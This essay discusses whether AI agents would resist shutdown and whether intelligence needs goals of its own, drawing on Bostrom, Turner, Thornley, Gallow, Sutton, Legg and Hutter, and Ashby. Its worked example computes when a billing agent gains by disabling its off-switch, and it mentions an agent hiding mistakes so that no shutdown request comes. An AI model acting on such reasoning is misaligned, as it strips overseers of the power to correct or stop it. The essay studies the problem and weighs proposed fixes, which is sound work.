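Having a goal is not enough to give a system a reason to preserve itself. A thermostat has a goal in the behavioural sense, but it cannot foresee that someone will remove its battery, so it does nothing to prevent this. An agent needs some understanding that shutdown would interfere with its goal, and a way to prevent shutdown without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. Omohundro includes bacteria among the systems with these drives, but a bacterium has no such understanding. It swims away from acid because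 evolution favoured cells that did so.

### A worked example

Suppose finishing the billing job is worth 1 to the agent and failing is worth 0. If the agent stays on, it has a 0.9 chance of finishing. There is a 0.3 chance that an administrator will shut it down first, but the agent can remove that risk by disabling the switch.

If the agent leaves the switch alone, it has a 0.7 probability of staying on, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If it disables the switch, its expected value is 0.9 − *c*, where *c* is the value it loses, by its own standards, by disabling the switch. Disabling the switch is therefore better for the agent only if *c* is less than 0.27.

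| What prevention costs the agent | Value of preventing shutdown | Value of leaving the switch alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.63 | Prevent |
| 0.05, for a little time and effort | 0.85 | 0.63 | Prevent |
| 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Neither |
| 0.50, for breaking an instruction it cares about | 0.40 | 0.63 | Leave alone |

The agent's survival has no value of its own in this calculation. In the last row, the agent also has the goal of respecting instructions, and someone has told it not to touch the switch. Shutdown would be just as bad for the billing job as before, but preventing it is no longer worthwhile.

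This restraint depends on the numbers. If the job were worth 10, prevention would gain the agent 2.7, and a loss of 0.50 would not be enough to stop it. A goal of respecting instructions therefore has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by breaking them, or else rule out breaking them. The agent has less reason to prevent a shutdown if a second copy would take over and succeed with probability 0.8. At the job's original value, leaving the switch alone would then be worth 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87, so prevention would be worthwhile only if the agent lost less than 0.03 by it.

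An agent that minds breaking instructions might also try to avoid receiving them. For example, it could hide its mistakes so that the administrator sees no reason to shut it down. The philosopher David Thorstad therefore defines the problem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) as designing competent agents that shut down on request and do not try to prevent the request.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

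The example concerns one agent with one job. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined how far the reasoning generalises. They modelled the world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and its reward depends on the state it is in. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

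A simplified case shows the main idea. Suppose a patient agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to being off, A and B. The agent will choose the option with reward 3, which is being off in two of the six arrangements and A or B in the other four. If the agent had nine states to settle in instead of two, being off would be best in only a tenth of the arrangements.

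Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × *E*[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *E* is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in which the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

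*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates their two main results. The first is that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. The second concerns two actions that lead to separate regions the agent could not otherwise reach. If one region contains a copy of the other, then for most reward functions the action that leads to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" refers to rearrangements of the same rewards among the states, as in the case with A and B. Permanent shutdown is a single state with no way out, so almost any other region contains a copy of it.

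These results assume that the agent always chooses perfectly, and they do not describe how an agent comes to have its reward function. Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to trained systems for later work. Thorstad argues that we therefore learn little about what any actual agent will do by counting rearrangements. His example is someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The person would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that does not mean the person came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making the person much more likely to commit a crime.

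Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If real agents would behave this way, developers could deal with a dangerous agent by offering it Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would decline because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose.

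This is a good objection to using the theorem as a prediction, but a weaker one to the chess robot argument. A billing agent has no reason to enter Dreamland, however large it is, because counting sheep does not reconcile records. It does have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reconcile records while it is off. People mostly give machines jobs that require them to be running, which supports the view better than a count of all possible reward functions does.

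Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the theory to trained agents in 2023. Thorstad explains that they treated an agent as equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it behave optimally during training. He finds this implausible because training also affects behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. That seems right, but it does not settle how an agent will respond to shutdown. If training rewarded thousands of finished jobs and hardly ever included a request to stop, the agent might well carry the habit of finishing into situations where it is asked to stop. Thorstad accepts that including such requests in training might make systems safer.

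### The off-switch game and Thornley's theorem

The argument so far assumes that the agent knows exactly what its goal is. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an "off-switch game" in which a robot aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. Suppose the robot's plan has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot leaves the switch to her, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 7. The robot has no incentive to disable the switch, because she would use it only if the plan were bad.

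This incentive to wait depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the robot is certain that its plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, so it beats acting immediately only if *e* is less than 0.3. The game also assumes that the robot already has the goal of giving her what she wants, and training a machine to have that goal may be the hardest part.

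Elliott Thornley's theorem (2024) concerns agents that do have a preference about what happens next. In Thorstad's summary, the agent faces a shutdown button that someone may press. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
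3. It prefers a higher chance of something it likes more.
4. It does not mind how probability is divided between outcomes it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
6. It does not care about interfering with the button in itself, only about the results.

So an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. In the worked example, the sixth assumption sets *c* at zero, so the agent loses nothing by preventing a press, and even a tiny advantage makes it worthwhile. The agent reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

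Thorstad does not challenge the first five assumptions, but he thinks the sixth is unlikely to hold once someone has asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which generally prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but prefers to drop them once he tells it to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on may do harm, as in the off-switch game. If the agent also cares about people's wishes, it will prefer to comply with the request rather than ignore it, even if both lead to the same result.

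Thornley argued that it would be difficult to train agents to be averse to interfering with the button. Thorstad replies that this aversion would need separate training only if the agent did not already care enough about what people want. Both points seem reasonable, and the underlying disagreement is about how strongly an agent is likely to respect requests. The last row of the table shows what happens if that respect is strong enough, but the theorem does not establish whether it will be.

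Thornley's own approach is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes a 2026 paper in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tried this in simple grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The trained agents chose between short and long games almost at random, but collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because a longer game may offer far more coins. A billing agent trained this way might not postpone a routine restart, even when its user would have wanted it to.

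### One goal and a whole set of goals

Thorstad's most important objection applies to the argument even without the theorems. Bostrom argues that because certain things would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent is likely to pursue them. But agents can have many goals, and what helps with one may not serve them all taken together. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. In the worked example, preventing shutdown raises the chance of finishing the billing job from 0.63 to 0.9 in every row of the table, but in the last row the agent still does better by leaving the switch alone.

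A defender can accept this and say that the agent in the last row does have a reason to prevent shutdown, but a stronger reason outweighs it. This preserves the claim that almost any goal gives a reason for self-preservation, but makes it much less useful for predicting what an agent will do. For that, we need to know what else the agent wants and how strongly, and Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis gives no information about this.

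The same objection applies to how far an agent would go. Many discussions of self-preservation are about whether AI could permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad argues that showing it could requires a much stronger premise than that agents sometimes seek power. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may place some value on the people who live in them.

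Thorstad expects capable systems to have goals that restrain them, partly because language models understand morality fairly well. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that such models do not pursue an instruction regardless of the harm, but weak evidence about what they do when they can act. A model could understand that people want it to stop and still give that less weight than finishing the job.

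### Random desires and fair comparisons

Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires. He treats them as a random sample from all possible desires, with no bias towards any way the world might turn out. In a single decision between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. This applies to a choice between shutting down and staying on, if no further choices follow.

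Gallow does find three biases in more complicated decisions. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or give it more choices later. As an example of the last bias, suppose an agent is offered five prizes one at a time, in a fixed order, and the game ends when it takes one. It will take the first prize only if it likes that one best. The chance of that is one in five, so it will probably wait.

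But Gallow argues that a preference for more choices is not the same as self-preservation. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent that has random desires and can commit to a plan is more likely to start by playing than by taking the safe option, because playing leads to more choices.

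The example separates survival from having choices, but only because the safe option ends the game. More often, shutdown removes an agent's later choices, and then the bias Gallow found will favour staying on. A more serious problem is that nobody trains a machine to have random desires. Gallow has asked critics of his approach which probabilities they would use instead. They could use whatever probabilities training makes reasonable. Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it, but he sets this aside to examine Bostrom's argument. The case for self-preservation is stronger for a system trained to finish tasks than for one with random desires. But training could also give the system a desire to stop when asked, and Gallow's random sample would be as unlikely to contain that desire as a desire to finish tasks.

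In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that whether an action promotes a goal depends on what the action is compared with. On the probabilistic account he favours, an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more likely than a particular alternative would. He applies this to the claim that almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Vast wealth would help with almost any goal compared with having nothing, but it often makes no difference compared with having a moderate amount. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

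Sharadin's argument works less well against self-preservation, because a shutdown often provides the comparison it requires. If an administrator is about to switch off the only billing agent, staying on is better for the job than being switched off. But by his argument, this job gives the agent a reason to stay on only until the records match, not for a year afterwards.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that agents will seek power. It argues that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks an agent's options, so the idea does not help predict what the agent will do. The idea is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Permanent shutdown is perhaps a similarly clear case at the other extreme, since an agent that is off cannot advance any goal, though it loses nothing if its only goal is to be off or it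 has already achieved its goal.

### What this means for a machine with no needs

If this view is right, a machine might resist shutdown without being alive, afraid or capable of suffering. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes such behaviour to a goal combined with the tools and information that make resistance useful. Chin also points out that people want agents to persist when something goes wrong, but that this persistence can lead an agent to treat a shutdown order as another obstacle.

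Jonas could accept all this and still say that the machine has nothing at stake. Shutdown would be bad for the agent only in the sense that the agent is trying to finish the billing job. If having something at stake means only having a goal that shutdown would frustrate, then step 3 is false. But this kind of stake depends on a goal the machine already has, so it does not help explain how the machine could have a goal of its own in the first place, as step 2 requires. A defender of machine goals still needs an argument that goals from training or from a user can be real ones.

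The two kinds of stake should also lead to different behaviour. A hungry animal still needs food after another animal of its species eats. But the billing agent's reason to stay on disappears when the records match, the user cancels the job, or another copy can finish it equally well.

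## Whether intelligence requires motives of its own

Step 1 of the argument against machine intelligence is that intelligence requires goals of one's own. This would be false if an intelligent system needed a goal but could get it from someone else, or if it needed no goal at all.

Bostrom defends his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

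If David Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, the machine could believe that counting sand is worthless and carry on counting. This is Bostrom's first reply to the objection that a really intelligent agent would realise that the counting is pointless and stop. The thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong, because the machine's desire to count might be stronger than any motive its beliefs gave it, or the machine might be excellent at planning without ever acquiring those beliefs.

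Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be extremely good at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays, which is intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

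If the thesis is right, intelligence does not require a survival motive, because survival is only one of many possible final goals. But every agent on the graph has some final goal, so the thesis gives no reason to think an intelligent system could have none. The thesis also relies on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so by his standard a machine that never questioned its goal of counting sand would lack part of general intelligence, however well it planned.

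In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself. All the intelligent animals we know of try to stay alive, which they attribute to evolution. Intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, much as horns did, and natural selection had already wired those goals into far simpler nervous systems. AI systems did not evolve in this way, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

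Zador and LeCun's evidence is mostly about dominance. For example, female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, which are presumably no cleverer, often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. This is a good reason to separate intelligence from the urge to dominate. It is less help with the urge to survive, since elephants of both sexes try to stay alive, and so does every other intelligent animal we could compare them with. For survival, the argument therefore depends on the evolutionary explanation alone. That explanation seems right, but it removes only one source of self-preservation, because a machine that never evolved could still protect itself as a means to some other goal.

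### A system that only explains

Zador and LeCun still describe intelligence as serving a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The proposal is mainly about safety. Bengio and colleagues think that highly capable agents could escape human control, and that much of the benefit of AI does not require agents.

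Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to check what agents propose to do. Suppose the billing agent wants to delete the old database. The company using it could ask the Scientist AI how likely this is to destroy records that exist nowhere else. If the answer is 3% and the company accepts at most 1%, other software blocks the deletion. The Scientist AI would need to know a lot about databases and about the agent, but it would not have to want the records to survive. They point out that a system can model agents, including people, without being an agent itself.

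They also consider how goals might arise unintentionally. A system's prediction about an election could influence voters and so affect the result. They therefore plan to fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, and to ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

The Scientist AI has a goal in a loose sense, because training organises its behaviour to produce accurate answers. But MacDermott and colleagues had a good reason for ignoring goals that concern only a system's own output, since anything that behaves consistently has a "goal" of that kind. (MacDermott is also one of the people behind the Scientist AI proposal.) If producing accurate answers counted as having a goal, step 1 would be easy to satisfy and would no longer count against machines.

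The proposal is a research plan, so it does not yet prove that intelligence without goals is possible. The hardest task for such a system may be choosing what to investigate. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities can guide the design of experiments. An experiment is informative if rival theories predict different results. But a system that only calculates probabilities has no reason to prefer an experiment about cancer to an equally informative one about sand, so people would have to tell it which questions matter.

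### Sutton's case for goals

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from reward, considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview, "You have to have goals or you're just a behaving system" (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). He relies on McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals" (*What is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007).

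Sutton's argument is about how a system can tell good actions from bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can try an action, see whether it brings reward and correct itself. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, and Sutton thinks that this doesn't make one reply right and another wrong. When Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this was not a real goal because predicting tokens does not influence them.

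This is a reasonable description of a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits the invoicing agent less well, because developers now also train models by reward, and the agent can change the program and see whether the tests pass. Patel similarly objected that models trained by reinforcement learning seem to have the goal of solving difficult mathematics problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. He thought mathematics was special because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned.

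Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) gives fluent use of language about a fifth or a quarter of the credit for intelligence. It also objects that a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, never change while people are using it. This does limit what most models learn from experience. But a person with severe amnesia can still be trying to get home, so a limit on learning is weak evidence that a system has no goals.

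Sutton's denial also fits poorly with a 2016 essay of his, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton asked there whether a thermostat has a goal, and borrowed Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when it is useful to understand it as having one. By that test, a language-model agent often has goals. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical commentary on the interview, calls the claim that language models have no goals absurd.

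Even if Sutton is right that intelligence requires a goal, his claim is much weaker than step 1, because he does not say that the goal must come from the system or have anything to do with survival. As one reader of the commentary remarked, "An intelligent servant is quite conceivable." When Patel asked what the reward should be for a general learning system, Sutton answered that the choice was arbitrary and could be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He would also like to add some reward for understanding one's surroundings.

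### What the Legg-Hutter formula requires

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started with psychologists' definitions and looked for what these had in common. Under the resulting definition, which Müller calls classical, an intelligent agent succeeds at goals in many environments.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

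The score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

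If there are just two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist with an expected reward of 0.1 in the simpler one and 0.9 in the more complex one scores 0.1/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.04. An agent with an expected reward of 0.5 in both scores about 0.08. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a low score to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and a higher one to a very basic program that can learn a little about almost anything. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment.

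The formula requires a goal, because without rewards there is no *V* to add up, but the goal need not belong to the agent. Legg and Hutter say that the environment defines the goal, since it determines what earns a reward. The agent enters the formula only as a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. If a hungry animal and a program followed the same rule, they would get the same expected reward in every environment and therefore the same score, even though only the animal needed anything.

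A survival motive would sometimes lower the score. An environment might give its entire reward for one action and nothing afterwards, and an agent that avoided the action to keep going would do worse than one that took it. Legg and Hutter give an example in which the more intelligent choice gets a person killed. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be answering "Yes" every time, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A very dim player might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the more intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

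They concede that an agent might be intelligent without having any objective, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. This suggests that the formula needs goals partly because it is a measure, just as an examiner needs questions to test the intelligence a student already has.

A definition can't settle what intelligence is. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist Legg and Hutter quote, defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your life. Legg and Hutter kept success in achieving goals but dropped the requirement that the goals be one's own. Jaeger could say that they dropped something essential, but he would then have to explain what an agent with a very high score on their measure would be unable to do.

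### Survival as one hard goal among others

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree with Sutton that intelligence requires motivation but deny that the motivation must be biological. They compare five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and conclude that an agent would satisfy all of them if it had motivation, could predict events, understood cause and effect, and learned from experience. They then ask whether any of these four properties requires a body.

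Motivation, as they use the word, requires an agent to rank some situations as better than others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, because it models which symbols tend to occur together but not which are better to have. The ranking must therefore come from "grounding", a consistent connection between the agent's symbols and things outside them. For the billing agent, matching records might be better than mismatched ones because of what customers actually bought and paid.

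Prediction needs no grounding, since language models became very good at it by learning patterns in text. To understand causes, an agent must be able to act and see the results, but it could do this with files or websites if they respond consistently. To learn from experience, it needs a ranking of outcomes and a method for finding actions that lead to better ones. Reinforcement learning already provides such methods in computer games. Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

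Some biologists trace intelligence to homeostasis, but Ma and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to survival, which they call "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a world that keeps changing. They argue that animals became intelligent because the task was hard, so another sufficiently hard goal, in a sufficiently complex digital environment, could make a machine intelligent too. This is close to the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. Ma and Narayanan broadly agree but add that the reward must be grounded in something useful in the real world.

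Finally, Ma and Narayanan describe a possible agent of this kind, a language model that works on the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A person gives it a goal, such as making a certain amount of money by a certain date. The person will transfer money or get past a website's check for bots if the agent asks, but may not contribute ideas. The agent might sell code fixes and small programs, compare their earnings and do more of whatever pays best. The goal comes entirely from the person, and the agent doesn't have to care about money. Ma and Narayanan say that even an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. They regard the ability to create new goals autonomously as a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general.

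Their argument does more to show that the four properties are enough for intelligence than that each is necessary. A successful Scientist AI would have no motivation in their sense, but if it explained a disease that had baffled everyone, most people would call it intelligent. They also exaggerate in saying that survival is hard enough to require intelligence. Bacteria have survived for billions of years with little intelligence. Survival was a hard problem for the ancestors of crows and people because of how they lived, and most organisms have survived by other means.

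This second point supports their conclusion. If survival alone does not make a creature intelligent, then what mattered was probably the difficulty of the problems that certain animals had to solve to survive. Anyone who thinks the survival motive itself was essential has to explain what it added. One answer is that hunger keeps an animal working at a problem without anyone telling it to. But training or an instruction might also produce that persistence.

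### Jaeger's seven marks

So far the question has been what to count as intelligence. Jaeger also made claims about what algorithms would be unable to do, and one can test these on what AI systems have done and on supposed cases that go further. Jaeger lists seven characteristics of general intelligence, following the researcher Herbert Roitblat:

1. reasoning, especially drawing inferences
2. solving problems
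3. learning
4. using common-sense knowledge
5. defining and adjusting one's own goals
6. dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
7. creating new representations of what one has learned

In 2023, he held that only the first three could be properly formalised, and that algorithms could not deal with the other four. He thought there had been very little progress on these problems since researchers set out to create general intelligence in 1956, and he saw no realistic prospect of that changing soon.

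Some of the evidence comes from the 2025 interview with Sutton, in which Patel pointed out that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He also said that software-writing agents were getting better at choosing designs that developers like. Ma and Narayanan also cite programs that predict protein structures and discover mathematical algorithms.

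A harder test is a hypothetical case in which a model solves the invariant subspace problem, which occupied mathematicians for decades. Rotating a ball moves most of the lines through its centre but leaves its axis in place. The problem asks whether something similar is always true in a certain kind of space with infinitely many dimensions. Specifically, it asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the origin alone, into itself. Suppose that the model constructs a counterexample in a few pages and that its argument is correct.

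Another hypothetical case is closer to ordinary work. A laboratory's staff give its agents research tasks that would take a person a few hours, and the agents finish about half of them without help.

Olympiad problems already require reasoning and problem solving, and the counterexample would require more. Jaeger could accept this, since he allowed that algorithms might outperform people at some cognitive tasks.

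Learning is a more mixed case. A model that wins gold at the Olympiad must have learned a great deal of mathematics in training, and an agent can use information from earlier in a task. But Sutton is right that most models, unlike people, do not keep learning by changing their networks as they work. The main technical obstacle is that a network tends to overwrite what it learned before when it learns something new. Sutton says this can be fixed, and proposes giving each weight its own rate of change so that most of them barely move. This remedy does not require the system to have needs.

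Everyday research probably takes some common sense, although a proof about infinite-dimensional spaces would be little evidence of it. An agent that monitors the training of a model has to recognise that one strange measurement is a recording error while another means that days of computing are going to waste. Jaeger argues that common sense applies only in the life of a social organism, so he might say that the agents merely imitate it. On that view, no result could count as evidence that a machine has common sense, so the fourth mark would no longer be a test of what machines can do.

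None of these cases gives much evidence that machines meet the fifth mark, setting goals. Examiners set the Olympiad problems, mathematicians posed the invariant subspace problem, and staff assign the tasks in the hypothetical laboratory. The agents there would have to set themselves smaller goals, because nobody can specify every step of several hours' research in advance. But these goals would be instrumental to the assigned tasks, and Jaeger means more than that by setting goals.

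Jaeger's prediction was boldest about ill-defined situations, and success in mathematics is no evidence against that part of it, because Olympiad problems and the invariant subspace problem are precisely defined. Software tasks are less well defined. Patel observed that a program library can meet its specification in many ways, and that models at first tended to choose sloppy ones. If developers now like the results better, the models are coping with a standard that nobody has fully written down. This is only modest evidence against Jaeger, because the developers still say what the library is for. The supposed research agents would be stronger evidence, unless the staff had kept the vaguest problems for themselves or made them more definite before handing them over.

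The seventh mark is creating new representations. Jaeger thinks that anything an algorithm finds was already implicit in its program and data. But every theorem is implicit in its axioms, and we still give mathematicians credit for finding it. A model that settled the invariant subspace problem in a few pages would probably have needed a new way of looking at it, because experts who had worked on it for decades would have found a routine calculation that short. It would be strange to deny this only because the model is a program.

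### Whether it matters who chooses the problems

People who accept step 1 can reply that humans still choose the problems and supply the standards for judging the answers. That is true of the Olympiad and both supposed cases, but it is also true of a doctoral student whose supervisor gives her a problem and whose examiners decide what counts as a proof. If she solves it, nobody thinks less of her intelligence because someone else chose the problem. The student does have goals of her own, but they may have little to do with the proof, which would be just as good if she found the problem dull and worked on it only for the salary.

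A better version of the reply is that choosing a good problem also takes intelligence, sometimes more than solving it, which seems right. But someone can assign the task of choosing, as when the person in Ma and Narayanan's example asks for money and leaves the agent to decide what kind of business to start. A university could ask a machine to find a question in geometry that is worth a year's work. The machine would need to know what mathematicians find interesting, which is different from being interested itself. None of the cases above shows that machines are good at choosing problems, so a critic could fairly say that an important part of intelligence remains untested, but it would not follow that the missing part is a motive.

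Jaeger's fifth mark, setting one's own goals, is also ambiguous. In his sense even bacteria set their own goals, because nobody gave them the goal of staying alive. But a bacterium did not choose to value its life, and it can't reconsider. If the mark only requires having goals that nobody assigned, a bacterium has it without being intelligent in any ordinary sense, so it would be odd to require it of a machine that could settle a famous problem. If the mark requires weighing goals and revising them, it is a much more plausible sign of intelligence. But people do this by considering what else they care about, and a machine might revise one assigned goal in light of others.

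The reply therefore changes the claim more than it defends it. Jaeger gave the lack of intrinsic goals as a reason why algorithms would be incapable of certain things. If machines with assigned goals can do many of those things, the lack of intrinsic goals is a poor explanation for whatever they still can't do. The remaining claim is that people decide what the machines' work is for. This is a claim about purpose and authority, and it may matter a great deal, for instance to who deserves credit for a proof. Someone has to want an answer before anyone has a reason to look for it, but the machine that finds the answer doesn't have to want it.

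Step 1 might still be true of much longer work. A task of a few hours ends before its purpose has much time to become obsolete. A system that ran for years without instructions would meet situations that nobody foresaw when giving it a goal, and it would have to decide which of them mattered. Animals can fall back on their needs in such situations. A machine might manage with a broad enough assigned goal, or it might drift or keep pursuing something that no longer had any point. If machines failed in these ways however capable they were at shorter tasks, and giving them needs fixed the problem, that would be good evidence that some kinds of intelligence depend on having a stake in the outcome.

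## Whether needs can be built into a machine

Nobody seems to have given a highly capable machine needs to see whether it copes better with years of unsupervised work. But since the 1940s, researchers have built simpler machines that regulate something inside themselves, much as animals regulate their temperature. If any such machine has real needs, step 3 of the argument, that machines have nothing at stake, does not hold for all machines.

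### Ashby's homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the best-known early example, the homeostat, at a mental hospital near Gloucester in 1948. It had four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each box sent the other three a current that depended on how far its magnet was from the centre, and those currents moved the other magnets. When Ashby pushed a magnet aside, it returned to the centre with some settings for the strength and direction of the currents, but with others the magnets swung further and further out.

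When a magnet swung too far, it activated a switch that replaced its box's settings with values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving to new positions until the magnet came back. The four switches had 25 positions each, so the machine could try 390,625 combinations. Ashby called such a system "ultrastable" and compared it with an automatic pilot. If someone connects an ordinary automatic pilot to an aeroplane's controls the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but would then try new settings until it found some that levelled the plane.

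The machine could also adapt to changes Ashby had not thought of when he built it. He once joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable until it found new settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings relied on it. *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds that the homeostat could recover from a cut wire in the same way, although the parts that did the selecting had no understanding of what they selected.

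According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Ashby described the machine as "comfortable" when its magnets were centred and "uncomfortable" when they were not. He modelled the magnets' positions on what he called essential variables, such as an animal's temperature or blood pressure, which must stay within limits for the animal to live. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) treats these limits as internal norms and finds them close to the enactive idea of intrinsic purpose. That seems right for the animal, but a homeostat with its magnets stuck at the edge was not damaged or in danger. Its limits were only the points at which a switch started to move. Ashby himself explained how easily someone could change such a machine's goal. A machine whose sensor turned heat into the signal it sought would seek hot places, and reversing the sensor would make it seek cold ones.

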